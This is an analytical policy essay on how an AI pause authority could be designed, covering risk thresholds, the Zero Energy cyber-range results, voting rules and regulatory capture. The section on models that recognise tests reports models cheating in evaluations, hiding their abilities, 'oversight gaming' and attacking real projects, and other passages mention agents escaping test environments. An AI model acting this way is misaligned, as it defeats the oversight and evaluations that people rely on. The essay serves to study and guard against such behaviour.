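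Suppose a pause costs each developer $5 billion, a missed danger causes $20 billion of damage, and a pause would prevent all of that damage. The authority should then stop a developer when the probability of danger is above 25%. One failed test is enough to stop A but not B, and a second independent failure is enough to stop both. If a pause would prevent only half the damage, perhaps because D continues in China, the threshold rises to 50%. B could then continue even after A had failed twice.

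Suppose a miss would cost $200 billion, and a pause would again prevent all the damage. The bar for a pause falls to 2.5%, which is below the 5% chance before any test. The authority should therefore stop every developer before testing and let each resume when its model passes, since a pass lowers the chance to 0.6%, below the bar. People will want a body that waits for failed tests if they think a miss would be a costly accident, but one that halts every model until it passes if they think a miss could be a catastrophe.

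### The ceiling of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project tries to set such a bar for the worst outcome by proposing a limit on takeover risk. The group starts from the 18-month race described earlier, in which regulation might cut that risk from 75% to about 40%. Assuming three companies at the frontier, it arrives at an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. Dividing a 40% risk of takeover by 54 gives 0.7% per company per month, or 0.9% after allowing for the fact that a takeover can happen only once. Conversely, a 1% monthly risk at each of three companies would together create a 42% risk over 18 months.

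The result depends heavily on how long the race lasts and how many companies are in it. Regulation would presumably make the race last longer than 18 months. If it lasted 30, the same 40% total would allow each company only about 0.6% a month. A fourth company running a 1% monthly risk for the original 18 months would push the total above 50%, even if every company obeyed the rule. A body that wanted to hold the total at 40% would have to tighten everyone's limit whenever a new developer reached the frontier.

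The group calls 1% enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group accepts a much higher risk because it assumes that China might not regulate at all. It would tighten the limit if China regulated and relax it if China sped up.

Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate a company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put company A's risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so A has to stop. If the third assessor had said 2%, the average would be 0.9% and A could continue. Nobody today could show that 3% is right and 2% is wrong. The group acknowledges that existing assessments such as METR's give no numerical estimates of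 risk, and that it is hard to define even when a takeover becomes irreversible. The ceiling is useful for showing how much risk a policy accepts, but risk estimates are much too rough for it to decide a close case.

### Zero Energy as a hard case

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published the kind of result a pause authority would have to rule on. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Zero Energy imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike in their earlier ranges,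 the testers left no weak route for models to find.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen before in its ranges.

These results have large caveats. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. The network had automated defences, but nobody was monitoring it. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly equivalent to an attacker's foothold in the network, though the models had no login details. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2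 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this network required.

The 12 successes can't count as 12 independent failures in the sense used above, because they all came from one network with one setup error. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do in others. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware are a better second source of evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones. The two testers agree that hacking ability has risen sharply, and Irregular's results show that it still has limits.

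There isn't much dispute about the threshold either. OpenAI counts a model as "critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and AISI says its results support the rating. Whether anyone should have to stop work because a model meets the threshold is still an open question.

For OpenAI, the result would have justified a short hold on the release, unless outsiders had already tried to break the model's safeguards and failed. AISI finished testing on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days, with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who wanted fewer restrictions. AISI's test couldn't show whether those measures would work, and they offer no protection if someone steals the weights. OpenAI's own staff may also use the model with fewer restrictions. When OpenAI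 introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said it had isolated such models more strictly, encrypted saved copies and begun monitoring everything they do. A pause authority could have inspected those protections and halted internal use if they were inadequate.

The case for stopping every developer is weaker. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for any other developer's model. GPT-5.5 caught up with Mythos Preview so quickly that another company may well have a model that could solve Zero Energy. A run costs only a few hundred dollars, so the authority could find out by testing B's and C's models. It should have ordered those tests before considering a general pause, and barred each company from releasing a comparable model until the tests were done.

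A pause would also have done little about the attacks now taking place, because halting new training doesn't disable models that attackers already have. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A pause could still give defenders time. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy by urging organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch faster (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*), which will take many of them months.

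### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, but the International AI Safety Report has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In April, AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sealed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

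OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people are grading, rewarding or monitoring it. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". OpenAI measures metagaming by reading the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. This method would miss a model that recognised a test but didn't write that down.

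When models can recognize tests, passes lose more of their value as evidence than failures do, because a model can hide its ability to break into a well-defended network but can't fake it. Suppose dangerous models learn to hide their abilities, so the earlier test catches only 50% of them instead of 90%. A model that passes then has a 2.8% chance of being dangerous, up from 0.6%. That exceeds the 2.5% threshold in the example where a miss costs $200 billion, so a pass is no longer enough to let a developer resume.

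Tests of how a model tends to behave can overstate the danger, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it believed they had real effects. But Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation while it was connected to the live internet, where any harm would have been real.

Models can also underperform because the tester stops too early. AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time or better prompts. A pass should therefore count only if the testers gave the model about as many resources as a determined attacker would.

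Evaluators can respond in several ways, most of which have drawbacks. They can make tests more realistic. AISI allowed internet access in its July tests partly to do this, and the models used it to target real people's projects. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which is safer but less like a real attack. Evaluators can also write new tests. OpenAI worried that its model might have seen an older set of software flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

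AISI has used an auditing game to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project suggests giving a suspect model some extra training on the task in question. If its score jumps after very little practice, it probably had the ability all along. These methods should help, but a pause authority would need to know how many hidden abilities they miss, especially before it ends a pause because a model passed its tests.

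### Who has to prove what

In August, OpenAI took on the burden of proof when it strengthened its protections for Astra because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Pacing based on safety cases would put that burden on every developer. Anthropic's October draft bill would instead put it on the government, which would have to show an imminent risk of great harm.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that outside testers may be unable to verify that a model is safe to release. Such a model stays off the market if the developer has to prove it is safe, but goes on sale if the government has to prove it is dangerous. The earlier arithmetic favours putting the burden of proof on developers when missing a dangerous model would be catastrophic, and on the government when the mistake would be expensive but repairable.

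A and B shouldn't necessarily carry the same burden of proof. Once A's model has failed a sound test, it is fair to make A show that it can continue safely, because A has the logs and knows how it trained the model. But if the authority merely suspects that B's model has "the same fault", B can't prove that it doesn't, because nobody has described the fault. The authority should have to name the suspected cause, such as a particular training method, so that B can show it doesn't use the method or has tested for the fault. If the authority can't name a cause within, say, 30 days, B should be free to resume while A remains paused.

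The evidence needed to end A's pause depends on what started it. If A's model behaved badly, A has to find the cause, remove it and pass tests the model hasn't seen. This can be slow. In late October, about three months after disclosing that Mythos 5 had attacked real software projects, AISI published its investigation into why.

If the trigger was an ability, A may not be able to remove it. Hacking skill that comes from being good at programming will probably stay unless A makes the model a worse programmer. A should then have to show that thieves can't steal the model, that its safeguards withstand expert attack, and that A can contain it during internal use. These protections would need rechecking after A resumed, because someone may find a new way around them.

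The authority also has to limit retries. Suppose a developer retrains its model five times without removing the danger, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing the test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is 41%, and the developer could present that version as fixed without meaning to deceive anyone. The auditor should count every attempt and reserve some tests for the final version.

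### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts researchers could measure. Nobody knows how often rival models share a danger, and the 50% in the example above is invented. AISI expects to test other developers' models. If the leading models from Anthropic and Google also solve Zero Energy, a failure by one company will be better evidence about the rest. Otherwise, an authority will have to test each company's models before ordering that company to stop.

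Researchers could also test how well assessors identify dangerous models. They could train dangerous habits into some models, mix these with ordinary ones and ask assessors to pick them out without telling them how many there are. If they found nine out of ten with few false alarms, a pause authority would look practical. If they did little better than chance, the fixed limits that Westover and his colleagues prefer would look wiser. The experiment could somewhat overstate the assessors' skill, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

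Estimates of takeover risk are harder to check, since nobody can score a forecast of something that would happen only once. Assessors could instead publish monthly forecasts of smaller events, such as a model gaining access to an outside system without permission, and compare them with what happens. AISI says it has had to raise its forecasts of AI hacking ability repeatedly this year. If assessors are too optimistic about small incidents, governments should be reluctant to trust them when they put the risk of a large one at 0.9%.

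Better measurement won't settle how to weigh the risks. Two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about stopping B at 18%, because one worries more about a catastrophe and the other about losing the lead to China.

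## Who would sit on the body and how it would vote

The members of a pause authority would have to judge what the evidence shows and decide how much risk to accept. If there is an 18% chance, based on the evidence, that developer B's model is dangerous, whether B has to stop may depend on who is voting.

### The American board that Trump considered

President Trump floated a body of this kind on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no possible members. As of 6 December, there were no reports that he had created it.

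Five days later, Trump instead created the task force that has since set the accord's deadlines. Its four leaders are all serving officials: Clayton, the intelligence director; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent as members.

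The task force has no budget or statutory authority, and its leaders would have conflicts of interest if it had to rule on a model. The Next Web's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. If he voted on whether an escape was serious enough to justify a pause, he would be prejudging his own investigation. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

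In October the task force did at least commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). But in December it took a joint position with the companies on the weaknesses that AI had found in cryptography. They repeated the government's view that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. That view may well be correct, but nobody independent of both the government and the developers had a vote on the position.

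### What each kind of member brings

| Member | What they add | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluator | Can tell a dangerous result from a badly run test | Developers may pay the evaluator's employer, and can cut off its access |
| Academic | Knows the research and has no product to sell | Grants, free computing power or hopes of a job from a developer |
| Security official | Knows what attackers can do, including from secret intelligence | The official's agency may use the model, or want to stay ahead of China at any cost |
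| Judge or lawyer | Can weigh disputed evidence and write an order that survives an appeal | Past or future clients |
| Public representative | Speaks for people who bear the risk and would lose the benefits | Ties to a party or campaign group |
| Developer's employee | Knows how companies train the newest models | Salary and shares |

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has long drawn on people from the industry it examines. *Title 49—Transportation*, published on govinfo, requires at least three of the board's five members to have technical standing in a field such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering. According to the NTSB, its vice chairman, Michael Graham, spent 22 years at the aircraft maker Textron Aviation, and its newest member, John DeLeeuw, was a safety director at American Airlines. If an American Airlines jet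 crashes, DeLeeuw can recuse himself and leave the decision to the other members.

Recusal works less well in a body that can pause every developer at once. A ruling that Developer A's model is dangerous may also stop Developers B and C, so a member who used to work for B has a conflict of interest in A's case. There are so few frontier developers that a strict recusal rule could disqualify the same members from every case.

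The authority would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules that cover the whole industry. When the NTSB sets up a special inquiry into an air accident, the inquiry's two public members may not have a financial interest in an aviation company involved in the accident, but they may have one in its competitors. The U.S. Code's *Establishment* section on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, is stricter and bars members from any significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or any of its contractors. An equivalent rule for AI would cover every frontier developer and probably suppliers such as Nvidia.

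Suppose a candidate for the body used to work for a frontier developer and still holds $2 million of its shares. A pause that cut the share price by a fifth would cost her $400,000, so she should have to sell the shares before she joins. An index fund that includes Google is a much smaller problem, and American ethics rules already exempt diversified funds. Members' future jobs in the industry are harder to deal with than their shares. Banning members from working for any developer for two years after they leave would help, but an engineer who could earn $1 million a year in the industry will want compensation for that.

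Evaluators and academics may depend on a developer without owning any of it. If the developer can end an evaluator's access the day after a vote, or withdraw the free computing power that keeps a university lab running, the member has something to lose. A legal right of access would protect the evaluator. The academic could disclose the support and give it up.

If the conflict-of-interest rules are too strict, few people who understand frontier training will qualify, because most of them learned it at a frontier developer. A reasonable compromise is to let current employees explain their systems and answer questions but not vote, and to let former employees vote if they left at least two years ago and have sold their shares. Security officials could also brief the members but not vote on a model their own agency uses.

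### Ways of choosing them

**Government appointment** gives members a public mandate. The president nominates the members of the National Transportation Safety Board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from the same party. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has the same party limit, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose its members. The president can ignore the list, though Congress could require him to pick from it.

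**Election by members** suits an industry with many firms better than one with a handful. Brokerages elect seven of the ten industry governors at FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had one vote each, any two of them voting together could fill every seat. A smaller developer such as Cohere would be subject to rules enforced by people its rivals had chosen.

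**Nomination by states** would matter for an international authority, because China won't readily accept a ruling against a Chinese developer from a panel with no Chinese member. The International Court of Justice allows a country with no judge of its nationality on the bench to choose one for its case, who can vote but not veto the ruling. The World Trade Organization took a greater risk by requiring every member state to agree on appointments to its appeals body. The United States blocked appointments, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear an appeal.

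Random selection makes it harder to stack a panel. Suppose a pool contains 30 vetted experts, six of whom quietly favour A. An official choosing a five-member panel could help A by appointing five of those six. If a computer draws the names instead, the chance that A's supporters form a majority is about 4%. There is still a 70% chance of drawing at least one of them, so random selection protects a majority rule much better than a rule that lets one member decide. However, two randomly selected panels may rule differently on nearly identical models. A permanent chair could reduce that inconsistency.

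A third party could assign the evaluators who supply the evidence. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, and it proposes a system for rating and assigning them so that a company can't shop for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. For example, a developer might pay a fixed fee to a central office, which would send the next qualified firm on its list. The developer could object to a firm because of a conflict of interest, but not because of its reputation for strictness. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

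These methods can be combined. The best arrangement for a national authority is probably for a scientific academy to vet the pool, the government to confirm it, and a lottery to select who hears each case. The government would then influence what kind of person serves without knowing who will hear any particular case.

### How many votes should start a pause

Suppose the authority has five members, who each judge correctly 90% of the time whether a model is dangerous, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. Under majority rule, a safe model triggers a pause only if at least three of them are wrong:

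$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.9\%$$

If any one of the five members can start a pause, all five must judge a safe model correctly to avoid a false alarm. If each member does so 90% of the time, independently of the others, the false alarm rate is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%.

| Votes needed for a pause | Safe models paused (false alarms) | Dangerous models not paused (misses) |
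|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The first row will appeal to people who fear a catastrophe, even though a lone vote for a pause comes with four votes against it, which are evidence that the model is safe. If 5% of new models are dangerous, as in the earlier example, a model that gets three of five votes for a pause has a 32% chance of being dangerous, while one that gets two has a 0.6% chance.

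If a pause costs a developer $5 billion and prevents all the damage, two votes would justify it only if failing to pause when the danger is real would cost more than about $860 billion. One vote would justify it only if that failure would cost more than $69 trillion, which is over half of the world's annual economic output. Someone who expects an AI takeover to end in human extinction could accept that figure and still want the one-vote rule, but a majority rule is better for smaller disasters.

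Adding members can make the decision worse. Three experts who are each right 90% of the time reach the wrong majority decision in 2.8% of cases. If two public representatives who are right 60% of the time on technical questions join them, the error rate doubles to 5.7%. Rather than leave the public out, the body should hold two votes, one among the technical members on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and one among all members on whether the risk justifies a pause.

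Members could also give numbers instead of voting yes or no, as the AI Futures Project proposes for its assessors. In the earlier example, the third assessor's estimate of 3% pulled the average over the 1% limit. If the three had voted on whether A was over the limit, A would have won by two to one. An average takes account of how worried the third assessor is, but it also lets an assessor who simply wants a pause get one by writing down 30%. Using the middle estimate, 0.5%, prevents this, but then one assessor's well-founded alarm would not change the result.

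### When members make the same mistake

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The members of a pause authority wouldn't judge independently, because they would all read the same logs, supplied by the developer, and the same testers' report. If the developer's model recognised the test and hid its hacking skills, it would look harmless to every member.

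Members with the same training can also make the same mistake, even when the data are sound. If they were all trained at companies that rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal its intentions, they may all clear a model that has learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

Suppose each member is still right 90% of the time, but half of each member's mistakes come from a shared cause of this kind, which misleads all five at once in 5% of cases.

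| Rule | False alarms, separate mistakes | False alarms, half shared | Misses, separate mistakes | Misses, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one member | 41% | 28% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.9% | 5.1% |

The one-vote rule now looks much less attractive. It still produces false alarms in 28% of cases, and it prevents hardly any of the misses that a majority rule would allow, because when everyone misreads the evidence, nobody votes to pause. Enlarging the panel doesn't help either, since a panel of a hundred would still be wrong about 5% of the time.

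Giving the members different evidence would be more useful. Two of the five could have their own testers, who would design a test without seeing the first team's test. Members should also write down their votes before they discuss the case, because a confident member who is wrong can persuade the others.

### Terms, removal and empty seats

The nuclear board's members serve staggered five-year terms, with one ending each year. A president can normally fill four of the five seats in a single term, so this arrangement gives less protection from politics than it seems to, though the party limit restricts whom the president can choose. With ten-year terms, a president would fill two. But an engineer's knowledge of frontier training may be out of date after two years, so technical members could serve short terms while lawyers and public representatives serve long ones.

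Members who hope to be reappointed have a reason to please whoever decides. Members of the nuclear board can serve at most two terms, and they can serve a second only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into their first. In practice, that means people who took over someone else's seat late in the term.

By law, the president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. A similar clause in a pause authority's statute might therefore fail to protect its members. A large pool is somewhat safer, because a president who wanted a particular result would have to remove everyone in it.

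Governments can also weaken a board by leaving seats empty. In October the NTSB listed four members for its five seats. If a pause always needs three votes, one empty seat raises the chance of missing a dangerous model from 0.9% to 5.2%, and two raise it to 27%, even if the members' mistakes are unrelated. A recusal has the same effect as an empty seat, so the authority should have substitutes ready for both.

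The nuclear board's law is designed to keep its seats filled. A president who hasn't nominated a successor within 180 days of a term's end must explain why to a Senate committee, and a member whose term has ended can stay on if the board would otherwise lose its quorum of three. If the board loses its quorum anyway, the chair can keep making recommendations for up to a year with the agreement of any remaining member, but only after telling Congress and waiting 30 days, by which time an escaped model could have done its damage.

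### Deciding at short notice

In an emergency, a pause authority would need to assemble a quorum within hours. Its members could take week-long turns on duty, as judges do on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance.

Suppose A's model escapes from a test network on a Saturday night. The member on duty can order A, B and C to halt similar tests for 24 hours. By Sunday evening, three members have met by secure video, and two of them can extend the halt to a week. A longer halt needs three votes from the full five members. If each member has a 10% chance of wrongly voting to halt, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 10% for the first decision, 2.8% for the second and 0.9% for the third, so the order most likely to be a mistake also lasts the shortest time.

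The rules must cover what happens if the members can't agree. A halt could end unless members vote to renew it, which favours developers, or continue until a majority votes to lift it, which favours caution. A board with an even number of seats, like the 10-person one Trump considered, could tie, particularly if each party filled half the seats. The president of the International Court of Justice can break ties, and in 1996 used that casting vote to settle the court's central finding on the legality of nuclear weapons after the judges split seven to seven.

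### Reasons and dissents

The authority should publish the vote count along with its reasons. On the earlier figures, a three-to-two vote means a 32% chance that the model is dangerous, while a unanimous vote means more than 99.9%. Developer B has failed no test and is entitled to know which level of risk led the authority to stop it. A written dissent would also give B's lawyers material for an appeal, which is awkward for the authority but encourages the majority to reason carefully.

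Members still have to discuss trade secrets and methods of attack in private. The law governing the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as published on govinfo, has a workable rule for this. A majority of the board can meet in private if it takes no vote, the general counsel attends, and at least one member from each political party represented on the board is present. The board must normally publish who attended and what they discussed within two business days. If the meeting concerned an active investigation, the board can wait until it adopts the final report.

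Whether the body should publish how each member voted depends on who could punish them for it. The US Federal Reserve names members who vote against an interest rate decision. The European Central Bank doesn't publish individual votes, partly to shield its members from pressure at home. A national pause authority could follow the Federal Reserve. An international one would do better to publish the vote count and the arguments without names, since a Chinese member who voted for a pause, for example, might be punished at home.

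### Comparing one panel with another

Pauses would be too rare to show which mix of members works best. Researchers could instead give several panels the same mock cases, some involving models with planted faults and some involving models without them. One panel might consist of five evaluators, and another of three evaluators, a lawyer and a public representative. If one panel was wrong in 5% of cases and the other in 10%, each would have to judge about 430 cases for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

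It would take far fewer cases to find out whether members make the same mistakes. If two members are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong in about two of 200 cases. If half their errors have a shared cause, they should both be wrong in ten or eleven. Independence could matter more than individual skill. Five independent members who are each right only 85% of the time would reach the wrong majority decision in 2.7% of cases, compared with 5.1% for five members who are each right 90% of the time but share half their mistakes.

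Mock cases can't show how members would vote when a former employer stood to lose billions. The authority could learn that only by checking, over several years of real votes, whether members with past ties to a developer were more lenient towards it than colleagues who had seen the same evidence. It would have to let an outside reviewer see individual votes, even if it kept them from the public.

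## Capture by developers, governments or campaigners

Capture occurs when a narrow group steers a public or neutral body towards its own interests, as happens on a small scale when a member goes easy on a former employer. The classic account is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This doesn't require corruption. If a rule takes $10 from each of ten million customers and gives the money to four firms, each firm gains $25 million and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer will spend a day fighting over $10. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new airline onto the main American routes since 1938.

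The costs of a pause fall instead on a few companies. In the earlier example, a pause costs each developer $5 billion, while the benefit is spread over everyone the model might have harmed. Developers will therefore fight a pause order much harder than the public will defend it.

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test. An accuser has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy repeatedly moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any special interest that affects what the state does. The looser definition is better for designing a pause authority, because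 campaigners and politicians could steer one too, but the stricter test is better for judging whether anyone has done so.

### Whose interests the body could serve

The simplest failure is a body that never pauses the developers who fund it. It might investigate every incident, publish long reports and always conclude that the evidence does not quite justify a pause.

A body could also protect its funders by stopping newcomers from catching up. Suppose a developer that funds the body has models that score 100 on a common measure of capability, while a newcomer's score 60. If the body halts training only for models above 90, the newcomer can climb to 90 during the pause and erase much of the funder's lead. The funder would therefore prefer a halt on all training, which keeps the newcomer at 60, even though that order looks tougher on the industry.

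A government could use the body against a company it dislikes, which is one reason the AI Futures Project favours fixed limits. Nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased, but the group expects it to be easier to catch a company bribing officials to ignore a breach of a limit on computing power. Westover adds that auditors without an agreed standard may favour one company for reasons unrelated to safety. The June order against Anthropic might be an example of government bias, but the secrecy around it makes that hard to establish.

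Finally, a single school of thought about AI risk could dominate the body without anyone acting dishonestly. In the earlier arithmetic, developer B's model had an 18% chance of being dangerous. A panel that expects a missed danger to cost $200 billion would stop B, while one that expects it to cost $20 billion would let B continue. A shared outlook could also help a particular developer, because members who think of A as the careful company may read its evidence more generously than B's.

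*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns about another group, the professions whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and journalists. They would have a reason to keep a pause going after the danger had passed.

### David Sacks's charge

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, particularly when they sell a single family of models, and that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. If the required audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 40% at one earning $50 million.

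David Sacks made a broader accusation in September, suggesting that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The most direct reply is that the rules would exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter requirements for companies that aren't at the frontier. Anthropic's June framework covers only companies with very large AI revenues or research budgets, so the company earning $50 million would pay nothing.

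VandeHei and Allen reply instead that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. This weakens the first reply, because if small models are dangerous, exempting their developers leaves a gap. But if the law covers those developers, Sacks is right about the fixed costs. A government could avoid both problems by covering small companies and paying for their tests.

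Others have made the same charge against Sacks. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the campaign group Revolving Door Project, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. That would also be capture, since companies can gain from having no rules, but it doesn't show that he is wrong about compliance costs.

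Some supporters of regulation share part of his suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but describes his plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic.

Sacks's charge doesn't yet pass Carpenter and Moss's test. He has shown how large companies could benefit, but Congress hadn't passed any of Amodei's ideas by early December, so policy hadn't changed. Intent is no easier to show. According to Olson, the investor Gavin Baker, who opposes concentrated control of AI, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his September proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. The charge is more useful as a warning about which companies a pause should cover. A halt limited to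 the most capable models would hurt Anthropic more than the small companies Sacks wants to protect, while a halt to all training could favor large companies, as he fears.

### How developers gain influence

Funding is the most obvious route to capture. Karpf compares embedded evaluators without government backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. METR avoids the most direct version of this problem by refusing money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses significant free access to the companies' models. Olson reports that critics also object to safety organisations taking money from groups focused on existential risk, so switching from industry to philanthropic funding can replace one suspected bias with another.

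Jobs are another route to capture. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level positions at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they work beside will eventually apply to join them, and that matching those salaries would make evaluators depend on funders with a stake in Anthropic. METR is a partial counterexample. It is funded by donors, and it promises on its *Careers* page base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. But base salaries exclude shares, which can be worth far more at a frontier developer.

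Hoping for a job doesn't necessarily make people lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia and colleagues tracked the careers of 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Overall, the lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had been more aggressive, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. An AI evaluator might similarly impress a developer by finding serious faults. But the lawyers usually went to law firms rather than the companies they had pursued, whereas an evaluator may well go on to work for the company under examination.

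Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it relies on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its pilot, including an option for participants to leave silently. METR also removed some details that supported its main claims and didn't mark every removal. This doesn't prove that METR softened its conclusions, but an evaluator with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to let participants leave silently.

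Officials depend on companies for expertise in much the same way. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. Fast innovation deepens this dependence, because an official's independent knowledge soon goes out of date.

Influence can also work through a shared outlook. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Regulators tend to trust people they identify with, look up to or know socially, and may adopt an industry's assumptions without noticing.

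The best-known study of these channels in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about American policy. Fifteen said companies gain influence by setting the agenda, 13 by advocacy, ten by capturing academic research and nine by managing information. Seven named the prestige of industry figures, and seven named influence over the media. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules or rules that overemphasise some goals, which is mostly the opposite of Sacks's worry about costly rules. The study collected opinions and didn't measure changes in policy, and it predates the developers' calls for binding limits.

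### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year randomised trial of factory audits in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in Gujarat had to submit a yearly audit, but each chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper, as an auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, needed recertification every two years and could lose its licence for false reports.

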